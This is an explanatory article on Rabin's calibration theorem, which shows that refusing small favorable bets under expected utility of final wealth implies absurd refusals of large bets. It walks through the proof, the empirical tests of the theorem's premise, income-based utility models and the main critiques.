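# Rabin's calibration theorem: what refusing small bets implies about large ones

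## What did Rabin prove, and how does the proof work?

Rabin's calibration theorem concerns people who maximize expected utility, meaning that they rank gambles by the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Economists have long used this model to explain why people buy insurance, or why they want a higher return on stocks than on bonds. In the model, people avoid risk only because an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are. Matthew Rabin showed in *Econometrica* in 2000 that this cannot be why people are cautious about small sums. If it were, anyone who turned down a slightly favorable small bet at every wealth level in a wide range would also have to turn down large bets that almost everybody would take. Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022), in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, count the theorem among the most cited theoretical results in microeconomics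 of the past 25 years. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), which derives a similar result for people whose choices are noisy, calls it the most prominent critique of expected utility's predictions across stakes of different sizes.

In 2001, Rabin and Richard Thaler turned the theorem into a quiz about Johnny, a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer. At any level of wealth, Johnny turns down a coin flip that would lose him $10 or gain him $11. We can call this a lose $10/gain $11 bet, and name other 50-50 bets the same way. Rabin and Thaler asked how much Johnny must stand to win before he accepts a flip that could lose him $100. No amount is enough, not even a billion dollars, although a few hundred looks like a sensible guess.

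### Utility, concavity and risk aversion

Write U(w) for the utility of owning w dollars in total. In the final-wealth model, which is the version of expected utility theory that Rabin attacked, a person looks past the gamble to what she would own afterwards. With $50,000 in hand, she judges a lose $10/gain $11 bet by comparing U(50,000) with the average of U(49,990) and U(50,011). (One can also attach utility to the gain or loss itself, and some of Rabin's critics do.)

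A utility function is concave if each further dollar adds no more utility than the one before, which means that the marginal utility of wealth never rises as wealth grows. Concavity makes a person risk averse because the dollars she might lose are worth at least as much to her as the dollars she might gain. In expected utility theory, nothing else can make her risk averse. Hansson (1988), *Risk aversion as a problem of conjoint measurement*, opens with a dialogue that shows why this is odd. A gambler prefers one copy of a book for certain to an even chance of none or three. His adviser calls him risk averse, but he protests that he likes taking risks and simply has no use for a third copy. Expected utility theory explains every refusal of a favorable money bet in the same way, by the lower value of additional dollars.

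There are two standard measures of how sharply utility curves. Absolute risk aversion, −U''(w)/U'(w), determines attitudes to bets of a fixed dollar size. Relative risk aversion is the same quantity multiplied by wealth, w, and determines attitudes to bets on a fixed share of wealth. The economist Miles Kimball credits the idea to John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow in the mid-1960s. Rabin later used the contrast between small and large risks that appears in the title of Pratt's paper, *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*.

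A classroom example shows how the two measures diverge. In *Recitation 4*, a set of MIT teaching notes, Goodman, Olssen and Vautrey imagine a homeowner called Alex who has $100,000, constant relative risk aversion and a 5% chance of damage to his house. He chooses a policy with a $500 deductible for $885 over a $1,000 deductible for $757 and a $250 deductible for $999. This ordinary-sounding choice requires a relative risk aversion between 243 and 727, which Goodman and colleagues call implausibly high. Even at the bottom of that range, Alex would refuse to stake $286 on a fair coin flip, however large the prize.

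Economists knew parts of this before 2000. Arrow had shown that an expected-utility maximizer with a smooth utility function will take a small enough share of any bet with a positive average payoff. This is because a smooth curve is almost a straight line over a short enough stretch, and a person with straight-line utility cares only about the average payoff. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, a chapter that accompanied the theorem, Rabin (2000) says that most economists understood this to be true in the limit, as bets shrink toward zero, but fewer saw that it also holds for $100 or $1,000.

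Hansson's numerical example is a person with constant absolute risk aversion who is indifferent between $7 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $21. Utility of this form has a ceiling, and her indifference implies that the $7 takes her 38% of the way to it. So she prefers the $7 to any lottery that pays with a probability below 38%, however much it pays. (Rabin rounds the figure to 40%.) One could still attribute Hansson's result, or Alex's, to the particular formula for utility, but Rabin's theorem doesn't depend on a particular formula.

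### The proof for Johnny

Rabin assumes that a person's utility depends on final wealth, increases with it, and is concave. He also assumes that the person turns down the small bet at every wealth level in some range. He does not assume a particular formula for utility, or even that the curve is smooth.

Take Johnny at wealth w. He refuses the lose $10/gain $11 bet, so the average of U(w − 10) and U(w + 11) is no greater than U(w). Rearranged, this becomes

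U(w + 11) − U(w) ≤ U(w) − U(w − 10).

In words, the next $11 is worth no more to him than the last $10 he already owns. Let r be the utility of that last $10.

Consider gains first. The next $11 is worth at most r. Suppose Johnny has won it. He would refuse the small bet at his new wealth too, so a second $11 is worth no more than the last $10 he now owns. But that $10 is the upper part of the $11 he has just won, and by concavity the upper dollars are worth no more than the lower ones. The $10 therefore carries at most 10/11 of the utility of the whole $11, and the second $11 is worth at most (10/11)r. The same reasoning applies at every step after that, so each further $11 is worth at most 10/11 of the previous $11. All the money in the world is then worth at most

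r(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

Now consider losses, in steps of $20. The first $20 costs Johnny at least 2r, because the second $10 he loses is worth at least as much as the first. Suppose he has lost it. He would still refuse the small bet, so the next $10 he could lose is worth at least as much as the $11 just above his new wealth. That $11 is the bottom part of the $20 he has just lost, and since lower dollars are worth more, it carries at least 11/20 of that $20's utility. The next $20 costs at least twice as much as the next $10. Two times 11/20 is 1.1, so each further $20 costs at least 1.1 times the previous $20. A loss of $100 consists of five such steps and costs at least

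2r(1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) = 12.2r.

No gain is worth more than 11r, and losing $100 costs at least 12.2r. So Johnny refuses, whatever the prize.

With an $80 loss the sum stops one step earlier, at 9.3r. That is below 11r, so the proof leaves open that a large enough gain could outweigh the loss. It still rules out modest gains. Nineteen steps of $11, or $209 in all, are worth at most 9.2r, so Johnny must refuse to risk $80 for $209. A twentieth step raises that limit to 9.4r, and the proof no longer shows that he must refuse.

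Goodman and colleagues show the same thing through marginal utility, using a person who always refuses a lose $100/gain $110 bet. Her refusal at each wealth level implies that marginal utility $110 above that level is at most 10/11 of marginal utility $100 below it. Marginal utility therefore falls by at least one eleventh for every $210 of wealth. After a hundred such falls, a dollar about $21,000 above her present wealth is worth at most 0.00007 as much as a dollar $100 below it. Rabin points out that this calculation understates how fast the value of money has to fall. A person with such preferences could not behave normally about salaries, houses or pensions.

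### Other bets

The proof also works for figures other than 10 and 11. The same argument holds if every sum is multiplied by ten, and a different edge on the small bet changes only how fast the steps shrink and grow. These are a few of the implications from a long list in Rabin's chapter.

| If she always refuses … | … then she also always refuses |
|---|---|
| lose $100/gain $101 | lose $10,000/gain any sum |
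| lose $100/gain $105 | lose $1,000/gain anything up to $1,570 |
| lose $100/gain $105 | lose $2,000/gain any sum |
| lose $100/gain $110 | lose $1,000/gain any sum |
| lose $1,000/gain $1,050 | lose $20,000/gain any sum |
| lose $1,000/gain $1,250 | lose $6,000/gain any sum |

The top row is perhaps the most surprising. A person who refuses a coin flip that would lose her $100 or win her $101 departs only slightly from risk neutrality. But if she refuses it at every level of wealth, she will also refuse any coin flip that could lose her $10,000, however large the prize.

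The proof is short when the small bet is very favorable. In 1963 Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down a lose $100/gain $200 bet but said he would take a hundred of them together. Suppose the colleague would refuse the single bet at any wealth, and let r be the utility of his next $200. Each further $200 is worth at most half the one before, so no gain is worth more than 2r. Losing $100 costs him at least r, and losing a second $100 costs at least as much again, so losing $200 costs at least 2r. No such bet that risks $200 can therefore raise his expected utility, however large the prize. Samuelson had used the example to show that his colleague was inconsistent in wanting the hundred bets, which together have an average gain of $5,000 and a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing anything. Rabin instead concludes that a theory which requires people to refuse the hundred bets wrongly explains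 why they refuse the one.

### A shorter proof and tighter numbers

Rabin's original appendix is hard to follow, and Balter and colleagues wrote their note partly because they had taught it several times. They found a few typos, including a missing factor of 2, but no real mistake. Their main simplification is to use steps of the same size in both directions. Johnny's last $10 is the upper part of his last $11, so it has at most 10/11 of that $11's utility. Since he refuses the small bet, any $11 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the $11 just below it. Going up, the steps shrink in value as before, and no gain is worth more than 11 times the next $11. Going down, each $11 is worth at least 1.1 times the one above it, so eight steps are worth at least 12.6 times the next $11. That is more than any gain can be worth, so Johnny refuses every 50-50 bet on which he could lose $88, whereas Rabin's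 argument needed $100.

If a person always refuses a lose l/gain g bet, she refuses every bet with a possible loss of k times g once (g/l)^k reaches 2. Rabin used multiples of l instead, which required the extra assumption that g is less than 2l and made his result less precise. Balter and colleagues also use concavity to interpolate between the steps, where Rabin used only the fact that more money is better. The improvement is sometimes large. For someone who always refuses a lose $100/gain $110 bet, Rabin could show that she refuses to risk $800 for $2,090, and the new figure is $6,716. The improvement is small for someone who always refuses a lose $100/gain $101 bet. Rabin's method shows only that she will not risk $400 for $400, which risk aversion already implies, and the new bound is $415.

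A better proof could not lower the $88 threshold much further. If Johnny has constant absolute risk aversion of about 0.0091 per dollar, he is exactly indifferent to the lose $10/gain $11 bet at every level of wealth. He would then risk $76 for a prize of about $570, but he would not risk $77 for any prize. Since he meets every assumption of the theorem, no proof can bring the general threshold below $76. The absurd result therefore comes from the assumptions, with almost no contribution from loose estimates in the proof.

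### A limited range of wealth

The result so far assumes that the person refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, which is a strong assumption that nobody has observed to hold. Rabin therefore also proved a version that assumes refusal only over a limited range of wealth. Suppose a person turns down a bet on which she could lose $100 or gain $105 whenever her wealth is below $350,000, and assume only that her utility is concave above that level. Then at $340,000 she will turn down a bet on which she could lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

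The steps are the same as before, except that they run out. Let r be the utility of the next $105 at $340,000. About 95 steps of $105 fit between there and $350,000, and each is worth at most 100/105 of the one before, so together they are worth at most 20.8r. By the end of them a further $105 is worth at most about 1% of r. Beyond $350,000 marginal utility cannot rise, but it need not fall any further either. In the other direction, $4,000 amounts to about 38 steps, each costing at least 1.05 times the one above it, and the total comes to at least 113.7r. To make up the difference, the prize has to supply some 93r from money above $350,000, at 1% of r per $105. That takes about a million dollars. The exact figure from Balter and colleagues is $1,015,102, against the $635,670 that Rabin got from looser bounds. (They start at $290,000 and let the range end at $300,000, but only the distance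 of $10,000 matters.)

This is also why the answer is "no sum" in one version and a finite sum in the other. If Johnny refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, the steps keep shrinking forever at a fixed rate, so their total has a limit and his utility is bounded above. No prize can then make up for a loss that lowers his utility by more than any prize could raise it. If he refuses the bet only over a limited range of wealth, his utility above that range may rise in a straight line without end, so some prize is large enough in principle. That prize has to be enormous because the line is nearly flat.

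Refusing a more favorable small bet implies refusing even more favorable large ones. If a person turns down lose $100/gain $125 bets whenever she has less than $100,000, then at $90,000 she turns down a bet that could lose her $600 or gain her $36 billion. Balter and colleagues describe their figures as sharper throughout, but their printed figure for this case is lower, at $29.4 billion. A refinement in their footnote, which adds one more step at the top of the range, raises it to about $36.8 billion.

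The theorem applies even when a person refuses the small bet over a narrower range of wealth than in these examples. Suppose someone with $300,000 refuses a bet to lose $100 or gain $110, and would still refuse it at any wealth up to $320,000. Outside that range, assume only that she prefers more money to less and that her utility is concave. The bounds derived by Balter and colleagues imply that, at $300,000, she must refuse to risk $1,211 for a million dollars.

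## Do people refuse small bets over a wide enough range of wealth?

Economists who want to keep expected utility theory mostly accept Rabin's proof but doubt its premise that people refuse a slightly favorable small bet at every wealth level in a wide range. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, calculated how risk averse a person would have to be to do so and compared the result with empirical estimates. They concluded that the absurd predictions about large bets arise only at levels of risk aversion far from those estimates.

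### How much risk aversion the premise requires

Take logarithmic utility, U(w) = ln w, which has a relative risk aversion of exactly 1 at every level of wealth. Someone with this utility turns down the lose $100/gain $110 bet only if

(w − 100)(w + 110) ≤ w²,

which simplifies to 10w ≤ 11,000. She therefore refuses if she owns $1,100 or less in total, and accepts if she owns more. With a relative risk aversion of 2 the cutoff is $2,200. With 10, which most economists would consider high, it is about $11,000. So the cutoff is roughly $1,100 times her relative risk aversion, and for ordinary values of that number a person with a house or a pension is far above it.

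A person with constant absolute risk aversion of about 0.0009 per dollar is indifferent to this bet at any wealth. Anyone whose absolute risk aversion is lower than that everywhere from $100 below her wealth to $110 above it will take the bet. Someone with $300,000 who refuses it must therefore have an absolute risk aversion of at least 0.0009 somewhere in that range, which means a relative risk aversion of about 270. If relative risk aversion stays moderate as people get richer, their absolute risk aversion must fall toward zero, so they eventually accept the bet. Watt (2002) had already made a similar argument in *Defending Expected Utility Theory*.

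Rabin would agree that 270 is absurd, but he and Palacios-Huerta and Serrano draw opposite conclusions from the same arithmetic. Rabin assumes that people do refuse the small bet, and infers that the curvature of utility can't be the reason. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano infer that an expected-utility maximizer does not refuse it over such a range of wealth, because they assume that utility is not so curved. Estimates of risk aversion cannot settle this by themselves, because an estimate based on large decisions, such as how much to invest in stocks, predicts what people do with a $100 coin flip only if expected utility theory is right about both. Researchers have to offer people the small bet to find out whether they refuse it.

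### Stocks as evidence

LeRoy (2003), in *Expected utility*, argued that people already accept such risks. He pointed out that the small bets in Rabin and Thaler's examples offer a better combination of risk and return than one day of holding common stocks, which people are generally happy to hold.

Some illustrative figures show what he had in mind. Suppose a stock fund returns 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%. Over one of about 250 trading days, the average return is then 0.03% and the standard deviation about 1%. A person with $10,400 in the fund bears a daily standard deviation of about $105 for an average gain of $3.33. The lose $100/gain $110 bet has the same standard deviation and an average gain of $5. (The comparison depends on the bet. Lose $100/gain $105 has an average gain of only $2.50, which is worse than the fund.)

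LeRoy's comparison is a good argument that a consistent person who cares only about her final wealth, and who keeps her money in the fund overnight, has little reason to turn down the coin flip. But it doesn't show that she would accept the flip if someone offered it. People rarely decide each morning whether to hold their shares for another day, and they may never think of the fund as a series of daily bets. A stockholder who refuses the coin flip would be evidence against the final-wealth model, and the comparison gives no reason to think such people are rare.

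In their *Response* (2002) to Watt, Rabin and Thaler wrote that dozens of laboratory experiments "show that people are averse to far more favorable bets ..." which they considered uncontroversial. Their critics replied that those experiments had tested something else, as discussed below.

### Does a shorter range help?

Rabin's best-known examples assume refusal at every wealth level up to $300,000. Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, answered Palacios-Huerta and Serrano by using a shorter range of wealth. If a person refuses the lose $100/gain $110 bet at every wealth level from her present one to $20,000 above it, she must also refuse to risk $3,450 for $10 million.

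Their calculation measures everything in dollars at her present marginal utility. As in Goodman and colleagues' version of the proof, marginal utility falls by at least one eleventh over every $210, so the first $20,000 she could win is worth at most $2,310 in these units. At the top of the range, a dollar is worth about a nine-thousandth of what it was at the bottom, so the remaining $9.98 million adds at most another $1,140. Each dollar she loses is worth at least one dollar in these units, so a loss of $3,450 outweighs the prize.

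The same person would not pay even four cents for a 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 million, which is worth $100 on average. Safra and Segal also extend the range of wealth downward. If someone refuses the small bet at her present wealth and at every level down to $30,000 below it, she must turn down a gamble that pays her $1 million with probability 1,699/1,700 and otherwise costs her $30,000.

These results address the doubt that a person would keep refusing from poverty to riches, but they are a much weaker reply to the argument from curvature. Refusing at $300,000 requires a relative risk aversion of about 270 whether the range is $300,000 wide or $20,000 wide. A shorter range makes the premise easier to believe only at low wealth levels. A person who refuses from $1,000 up to $21,000 needs a relative risk aversion of about 19 at the top of that range, which is high but not in the hundreds.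 Safra and Segal say only that the objection is "less compelling" over short intervals.

### Different people at different wealth

At first the premise rested mainly on intuition. Ariel Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, recalls being impressed partly because Rabin's argument used a mental experiment that "rings true without the need to be verified." Cox and Sadiraj (2008), in *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small*, found it ironic that behavioral economists had rejected a theory of behavior without observing any behavior.

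Barberis, Huang and Thaler (2006), in *Individual Preferences, Monetary Gambles, and Stock Market Participation*, started from evidence that people often turn down small favorable gambles. Cox and Sadiraj describe an earlier version of the study, in which Barberis, Huang and Thaler offered a hypothetical lose $500/gain $550 bet to MBA students, financial advisers, investment officers and investor clients. About half said they would refuse it. The study did not report how much these people owned, but a person with logarithmic utility takes this bet if she has more than $5,500. To refuse it with $300,000, she would need a relative risk aversion of about 55. People also refused a bet for real money. Only 10% of a group of MBA students were willing to play a lose $100/gain $110 bet.

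Cox and Sadiraj object that each of these people made one choice at one level of wealth, whereas Rabin's premise is that the same person would refuse at many levels. Even if researchers found a different person refusing at each level of wealth from $100 to $300,000, each could have a different utility function, and all of those functions could imply reasonable choices about large bets.

Cox and Sadiraj prove this with smooth curves, but a kinked line shows it more simply. Imagine a person whose utility rises by 1 for each dollar up to her present wealth, and by 0.9 for each dollar above it. Losing $100 lowers her utility by 100 and winning $110 raises it by 99, so she refuses a 50-50 bet between the two. Yet she would risk losing $10,000 to win $11,200 at the same odds, and she would accept the small bet if she became more than $10 richer or poorer. A population of such people, each with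 the kink at her own wealth, would refuse the small bet in a survey without making any of the absurd choices in Rabin's tables.

This is logically correct, so the survey does not rule out expected utility. But it is hard to believe as an account of real people, because each person's utility would need a sharp bend at almost exactly the wealth she had on the day of the survey. Even a modest stock portfolio can gain or lose more than $10 in a morning. If the bend moves with her wealth, she is judging gains and losses relative to her current wealth, which is loss aversion and not a fixed utility of final wealth.

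### Changing one person's wealth

To close the gap, Cox and Sadiraj proposed giving the same person different amounts of money and offering her the same bet each time. The experimenter offers a choice between a certain sum, say $50, and an even chance of $42 or $60. For someone who cares about final wealth, this is the same as receiving $50 and then being offered an even chance of losing $8 or gaining $10. The experimenter changes her wealth by changing the certain sum.

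Cox, Sadiraj and their colleagues ran a test of this kind in Calcutta. Subjects chose between a certain number of rupees and an even chance of 20 rupees less or 30 rupees more. The certain sums ran from 100 to 6,000 rupees, when 50 rupees was about a day's pay for these subjects. Logarithmic utility would make a person refuse the bet only if she had 60 rupees or less. The researchers looked for people who took the certain sum at four or more consecutive levels. Each refusal implies that marginal utility drops by at least a third across the bet, so after four refusals a rupee is worth at most a fifth of what it was, a very steep fall for an increase in wealth of about 80 days' pay. The researchers estimated that about half of the subjects followed this pattern, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 29% to 70%, and Cox and Sadiraj asked for larger samples.

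A much larger experiment had the opposite result. In *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) gave 590 students at Georgia State University 28 such choices each, among 100 choices in total. They drew one of the 100 at random to pay out. The certain sum was between $15 and $30 in half of the 28 choices and between $120 and $135 in the other half. The same bets appeared at both levels, so students faced lose $8/gain $10, for instance, at $15 and again at $135. The risky option always had a slightly higher average payoff. The estimated probability of choosing the safe option was 68% at $15 and 56% at $30, but 38% at $120 and 33% at $135. On average, students stopped favoring the safe option at around $60, but this figure is interpolated because no choice had a certain sum between $30 and $120.

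Harrison and colleagues conclude that the premise is false for this population. They also say that Rabin and Thaler's reply to Watt misread the experimental literature, because the earlier experiments had not varied each subject's wealth. A range of $120 is wide enough to matter for bets this favorable. If a student refused the lose $8/gain $10 bet at every wealth level in that range, the last $10 would be worth less than a tenth as much to them as the first $10.

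The result counts against Rabin's premise, but it is also hard to reconcile with the final-wealth model. A student with logarithmic utility refuses a lose $8/gain $10 bet only if she has $40 or less, and most students have more than that in the bank, so the refusals at $15 already need explaining. It is also odd that another $120 changed so many decisions, since the students' wealth outside the laboratory must have differed by far more than that. The pattern makes more sense if they ignored their bank balances and thought only about the money on the screen, where $8 is more than half of $15 but a small part of $135.

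Gu, Walker and Yoo (2025), in *Narrow Framing in Risk Aversion Experiments*, combined data from three experiments with survey measures of the subjects' finances. They replicated an earlier Danish finding that people evaluate experimental payoffs in isolation from their own wealth. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that their own design assumes subjects add the laboratory money to their other wealth. If subjects don't, the experiment varies the sums on offer but not wealth in the sense the theorem needs, so it can't show whether a person would refuse the same bet after a raise or an inheritance. It also can't rule out that some people refuse across the whole range, because the estimates are averages and about a third of choices were still safe at $135.

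### When the odds are a matter of opinion

All of this assumes that the person believes the coin is fair. *Calibrating the Subjective* (Whitmeyer 2024) drops that assumption. The decision maker has her own probability of winning, which an observer does not know, and her utility can be any increasing, concave function of final wealth. Suppose she refuses a bet at one level of wealth, or even at all of them. Whatever her belief and utility function, she must then refuse any bet on the same event that could lose her at least as much and offers no better ratio of gain to loss, but her refusal implies nothing about other bets. For example, refusing lose $100/gain $110 implies that she refuses lose $1,000/gain $1,100, but not that she refuses lose $1,000/gain $1,200 or a bet that could win her millions.

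Pessimism about the odds can explain the refusals that Rabin attributed to curvature. A person with linear utility refuses a bet that loses $100 or gains $110 if she thinks her chance of winning is below 47.6%, yet she has no exaggerated fear of large bets. Whitmeyer applies this to laboratory gambles too, since people need not accept the odds that an experimenter announces.

For coin flips, letting her choose heads or tails limits this escape, because she cannot believe that both sides have less than a 47.6% chance. If she refuses to bet on either one, and money is worth the same to her however the coin lands, we can add the inequalities implied by her two refusals. Her belief cancels out, leaving the inequality from which Rabin's proof begins. Whitmeyer's result is more useful for risks without agreed odds, such as a business venture or a bet on a match, where an observer can learn very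 little about curvature from a single refusal.

Rabin and the critics who deny his premise agree that an expected-utility maximizer with ordinary curvature accepts almost any small bet that has known odds and a positive expected value. For example, if she has $300,000 and a relative risk aversion of 10, she will risk losing $100 on a fair coin flip when she stands to win more than about $100.34. A $110 gain exceeds the $100 loss by $10, roughly thirty times the margin she needs.

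## What must an expected-utility maximizer do, and does it matter what its utility is about?

Rabin's theorem implies that an agent who maximizes the expected utility of final wealth must be either nearly risk neutral about modest risks or absurdly cautious about large ones. She can't be both a little cautious about $100 and reasonably cautious about $10,000, although most people seem to want that combination.

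How close to risk-neutral she must be depends on her risk premium, the amount she would pay to swap a gamble for its average payoff. For small risks, the premium is about half her absolute risk aversion times the gamble's variance, which grows with the square of the stake. Suppose she has $300,000 and a relative risk aversion of 10. She would pay about $1.50 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $300, about $150 if the stake were $3,000, and about $13,300 if it were $30,000. So she can be very cautious about risking a tenth of her wealth and still be nearly neutral about risking a thousandth of it.

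Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Resolving Rabin's paradox* that preferences should be close to risk neutral when the stakes are small. Following this advice can save money on insurance. Alex, the homeowner in the MIT teaching notes, paid an extra $128 to lower his deductible by $500. Damage had a 5% chance of happening, so the lower deductible saves him $25 on average. With wealth of $100,000 and a relative risk aversion of 10, he should pay no more than about $27 for it.

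### One bet or a hundred

Samuelson's colleague refused a single bet to win $200 or lose $100 but wanted a hundred of them. He has to change one of those answers if he would refuse the single bet at any wealth he might reach while playing the hundred. After 99 bets, the last one is a single bet at his new wealth, so he would rather stop. He therefore prefers 99 bets to 100, by the same reasoning 98 to 99, and so on down to none. He can keep both answers only if a few wins or losses would make him willing to take the single bet.

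It would be strange to change the other answer and refuse the hundred bets, since he loses money on them only if he wins 33 flips or fewer. The chance of that is 1 in 2,300, a figure Rabin and Thaler published in 2001 to correct the 1 in 700 that Rabin had given a year earlier. The chance of losing $1,000 or more is about 1 in 25,000.

The sensible change is for him to accept the single bet. With logarithmic utility, he should refuse it only if his total wealth is $200 or less. With $300,000 and a relative risk aversion of 10, the bet is worth about $49.62 to him, slightly less than its average gain of $50. If he cares only about final wealth, he has no good reason to require the other ninety-nine bets before accepting one.

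### Who is easier to exploit?

A common defense of expected utility theory is that a trader can exploit anyone who violates it by selling her a series of deals that each look attractive but together leave her worse off. Rabin and Thaler replied in 2001 that an expected-utility maximizer who is cautious about small risks is far easier to exploit, because she must be cautious about large ones too.

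Suppose that at any level of wealth she would pay $55, which is $5 more than the average loss, to get rid of an even chance of losing $100. Compared with paying, going uninsured would leave her either $55 richer or $45 poorer, so buying the insurance amounts to refusing a 50-50 bet to lose $45 or gain $55. Because she would refuse that bet at any level of wealth, the bound from Balter and colleagues implies that she refuses every 50-50 bet on which she could lose $220, whatever the prize.

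She would therefore pay $55,000 to get rid of an even chance of losing $100,000, which gives the insurer an average profit of $5,000. The insurer could even charge her $99,780. At that price, going without insurance would be an even bet between losing a further $220 and saving $99,780, and she refuses all such bets.

A person who frames narrowly, judging each gamble apart from her wealth and other risks, can overpay by $5 on the small policy without overpaying on the large one. Rabin and Thaler argue that such people lose small sums, one at a time. Those sums can add up, as Alex's premiums would over many years, but no single deal takes most of a person's wealth.

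### Utility of income

So far the agent's utility has been about final wealth, but expected utility theory doesn't require this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory in the 1940s from axioms about how a consistent person ranks lotteries over "prizes." The central axiom, independence, requires that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Cox and Sadiraj (2006), in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, point out that the axioms leave open what the prizes are. They could be total wealth, income from the gamble, or bundles of goods, and each choice gives a different expected utility model.

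Their example of an income model uses this utility function, where y is the number of dollars gained or lost:

u(y) = 0.1 + 0.9y if y is below 1

u(y) = y^0.9 if y is 1 or more

The function is a straight line for losses and bends gently for gains. An agent with this function gets a utility of 0.1 from doing nothing. Losing $100 gives her −89.9 and winning $110 gives her 68.7, an average of −10.6, so she refuses the bet. She does so at every level of wealth, because wealth does not appear in the formula. She would need a prize of about $149 to risk $100.

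Yet she accepts a coin flip to lose $1,680 or gain $3,412, whereas a final-wealth maximizer who always refused the small bet would not risk $1,680 on a coin flip for any prize. She also accepts coin flips to lose $10,000 or gain $24,760, and to lose $20,000 or gain $53,470. Her demands are fairly cautious but not absurd.

Rabin's proof fails in the income model because each step relies on the person refusing the bet at a new wealth level. In this model, each new refusal only gives the same inequality between the utilities at −100 and +110, and it places no limit on the value of larger gains.

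Economists already use utility of income, especially in auction theory. Take a sealed-bid auction with two bidders whose private values for the item are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where the winner pays her own bid. If each bidder's utility from a profit of y is y^r, with r between 0 and 1, the standard solution is for each to bid her value divided by 1 + r. A risk-neutral bidder, for whom r is 1, bids half her value. A bidder with r equal to 0.5 bids two thirds of hers, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning. Cox and Sadiraj show that these bids are not best responses to each other if utility depends on final wealth.

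The income model's obvious weakness is that wealth doesn't affect how the agent treats risk. She demands the same prize for risking $20,000 whether she owns $25,000 or $25 million. Cox and Sadiraj therefore propose a utility function that takes initial wealth and income as separate arguments instead of simply adding them together. They show that the usual ways of comparing two people's risk aversion carry over to this function, and they give an example that avoids Rabin's conclusion.

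Wealth hardly matters in that example, though, because it enters only through the term e^(−w), which is already below 10^(−43) for someone with $100. The agent therefore again needs about $149 to risk $100 and $3,411 to risk $1,680. The example shows that a two-argument function can avoid the theorem's conclusion, but in a realistic one, wealth would have to matter at ordinary levels.

### The same money in a different order

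An agent who escapes the theorem in this way can choose differently between the same final outcomes. The income agent refuses the lose $100/gain $110 bet. But if she is first given $110 and must then choose between a sure loss of $110 and an even chance of losing $210 or nothing, she gambles, because the sure loss has a utility of −98.9 and the gamble has an expected utility of −94.4. Compared with where she started, the sure loss leaves her even and the gamble leaves her $100 down or $110 up, the same outcomes as refusing or taking the original bet.

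A two-argument function does not solve this problem. To choose the same way before and after receiving the $110, an agent must rank gambles over final outcomes the same way regardless of how the money is split between wealth and income. That makes her a final-wealth maximizer, and if she always refuses the small bet, Rabin's theorem applies to her. Cox and Sadiraj acknowledge that their model permits some anomalies, and they exclude from their paper money pumps, which are cycles of trades that drain an agent's wealth. Lindsay (2013) argues more generally in *The arguments of utility* that income models can predict preference reversals caused by framing.

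The cost can also be a certain loss of money. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that if a person judges each decision separately and doesn't have constant absolute risk aversion, she will pick a dominated combination in some pair of independent choices. Another available combination would give her at least as high a chance of reaching every level of wealth, and a higher chance of reaching some.

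We can easily construct a pair of this kind for the income agent. Offered $465 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, she takes the $465. Offered a sure loss of $501 or an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing, she takes the gamble, because she is risk neutral about losses. Together, her choices leave her $465 up or $535 down, with equal probability. The two options she rejected would have left her $499 up or $501 down, also with equal probability, which is $34 better either way.

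A person with constant absolute risk aversion can judge her choices separately without choosing dominated pairs, but this doesn't help defend the income model. With that kind of utility, wealth makes no difference to choices in the final-wealth model either, so the two models coincide, and an agent who refuses the small bet must also refuse the enormous ones. An income model can avoid Rabin's conclusion only with some other utility function, and every other one can lead a person who judges her choices separately to choose a dominated pair.

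The agent could protect herself by adding up the two offers before choosing, but then she needs a rule for what to add up. Yesterday's winnings and tomorrow's wages are income too, and if she includes everything, her utility is about final wealth again.

Real people do choose combinations of bets that are worse than others available to them. Rabin and Weizsäcker adapted an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people made two choices at once. One was between £2.40 for certain and a 25% chance of £10. The other was between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. Anyone who takes the sure gain and the risky loss ends up 10 pence worse off, at every outcome, than someone who does the opposite. With real money at these stakes, 28% of participants did so, and with hypothetical stakes a hundred times larger, about 60% did. When participants saw the combined outcomes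 instead, the rate fell to zero in the laboratory and 6% in a survey of the US population.

### Is the income model still expected utility?

Ariel Rubinstein agrees with Cox and Sadiraj that Rabin's target is the use of final wealth as the prize. In *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, he says he still teaches the theorem, but to show the problems that arise when economists apply expected utility theory. He finds it plausible that someone with $1,000 would refuse a lose $10/gain $11 bet, but that the same person starting with nothing would prefer an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a certain $1,000. In the second case all the prizes look alike, so she may choose the option with the higher average.

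He also sees the difficulty this creates. Suppose she starts with nothing and chooses the gamble, but then receives the $1,000 first and gets a last chance to decline the coin flip. Her preferences at different levels of wealth conflict, so we can't tell what she will do without an added assumption about which preference she acts on.

Rubinstein (2006), in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, argues that absurd conclusions of this kind are not unique to expected utility. His example is Adam, who ranks lifetime schedules of apples and is impatient. If he has no apple today, he will give up two tomorrow to get one now. If he has one, he will give up one tomorrow to get a second now. Adam would therefore swap one apple on each of the next two days for two apples tomorrow, then swap those two for one apple today. By repeating such swaps, he would give up an apple a day for 2^17 days (about 359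 years), beginning on day 18, to have one apple now.

Adam can avoid this by letting his preferences depend on the date, much as the income agent lets hers depend on current wealth. But suppose he looks only two days ahead and would rather eat an apple tomorrow than today. Whenever he is about to eat one, Eve can offer him an additional apple tomorrow in exchange for it, and he never eats. Rubinstein doubts that any set of assumptions stays sensible far from the setting it was devised for, so he would not discard a model for producing one absurd result.

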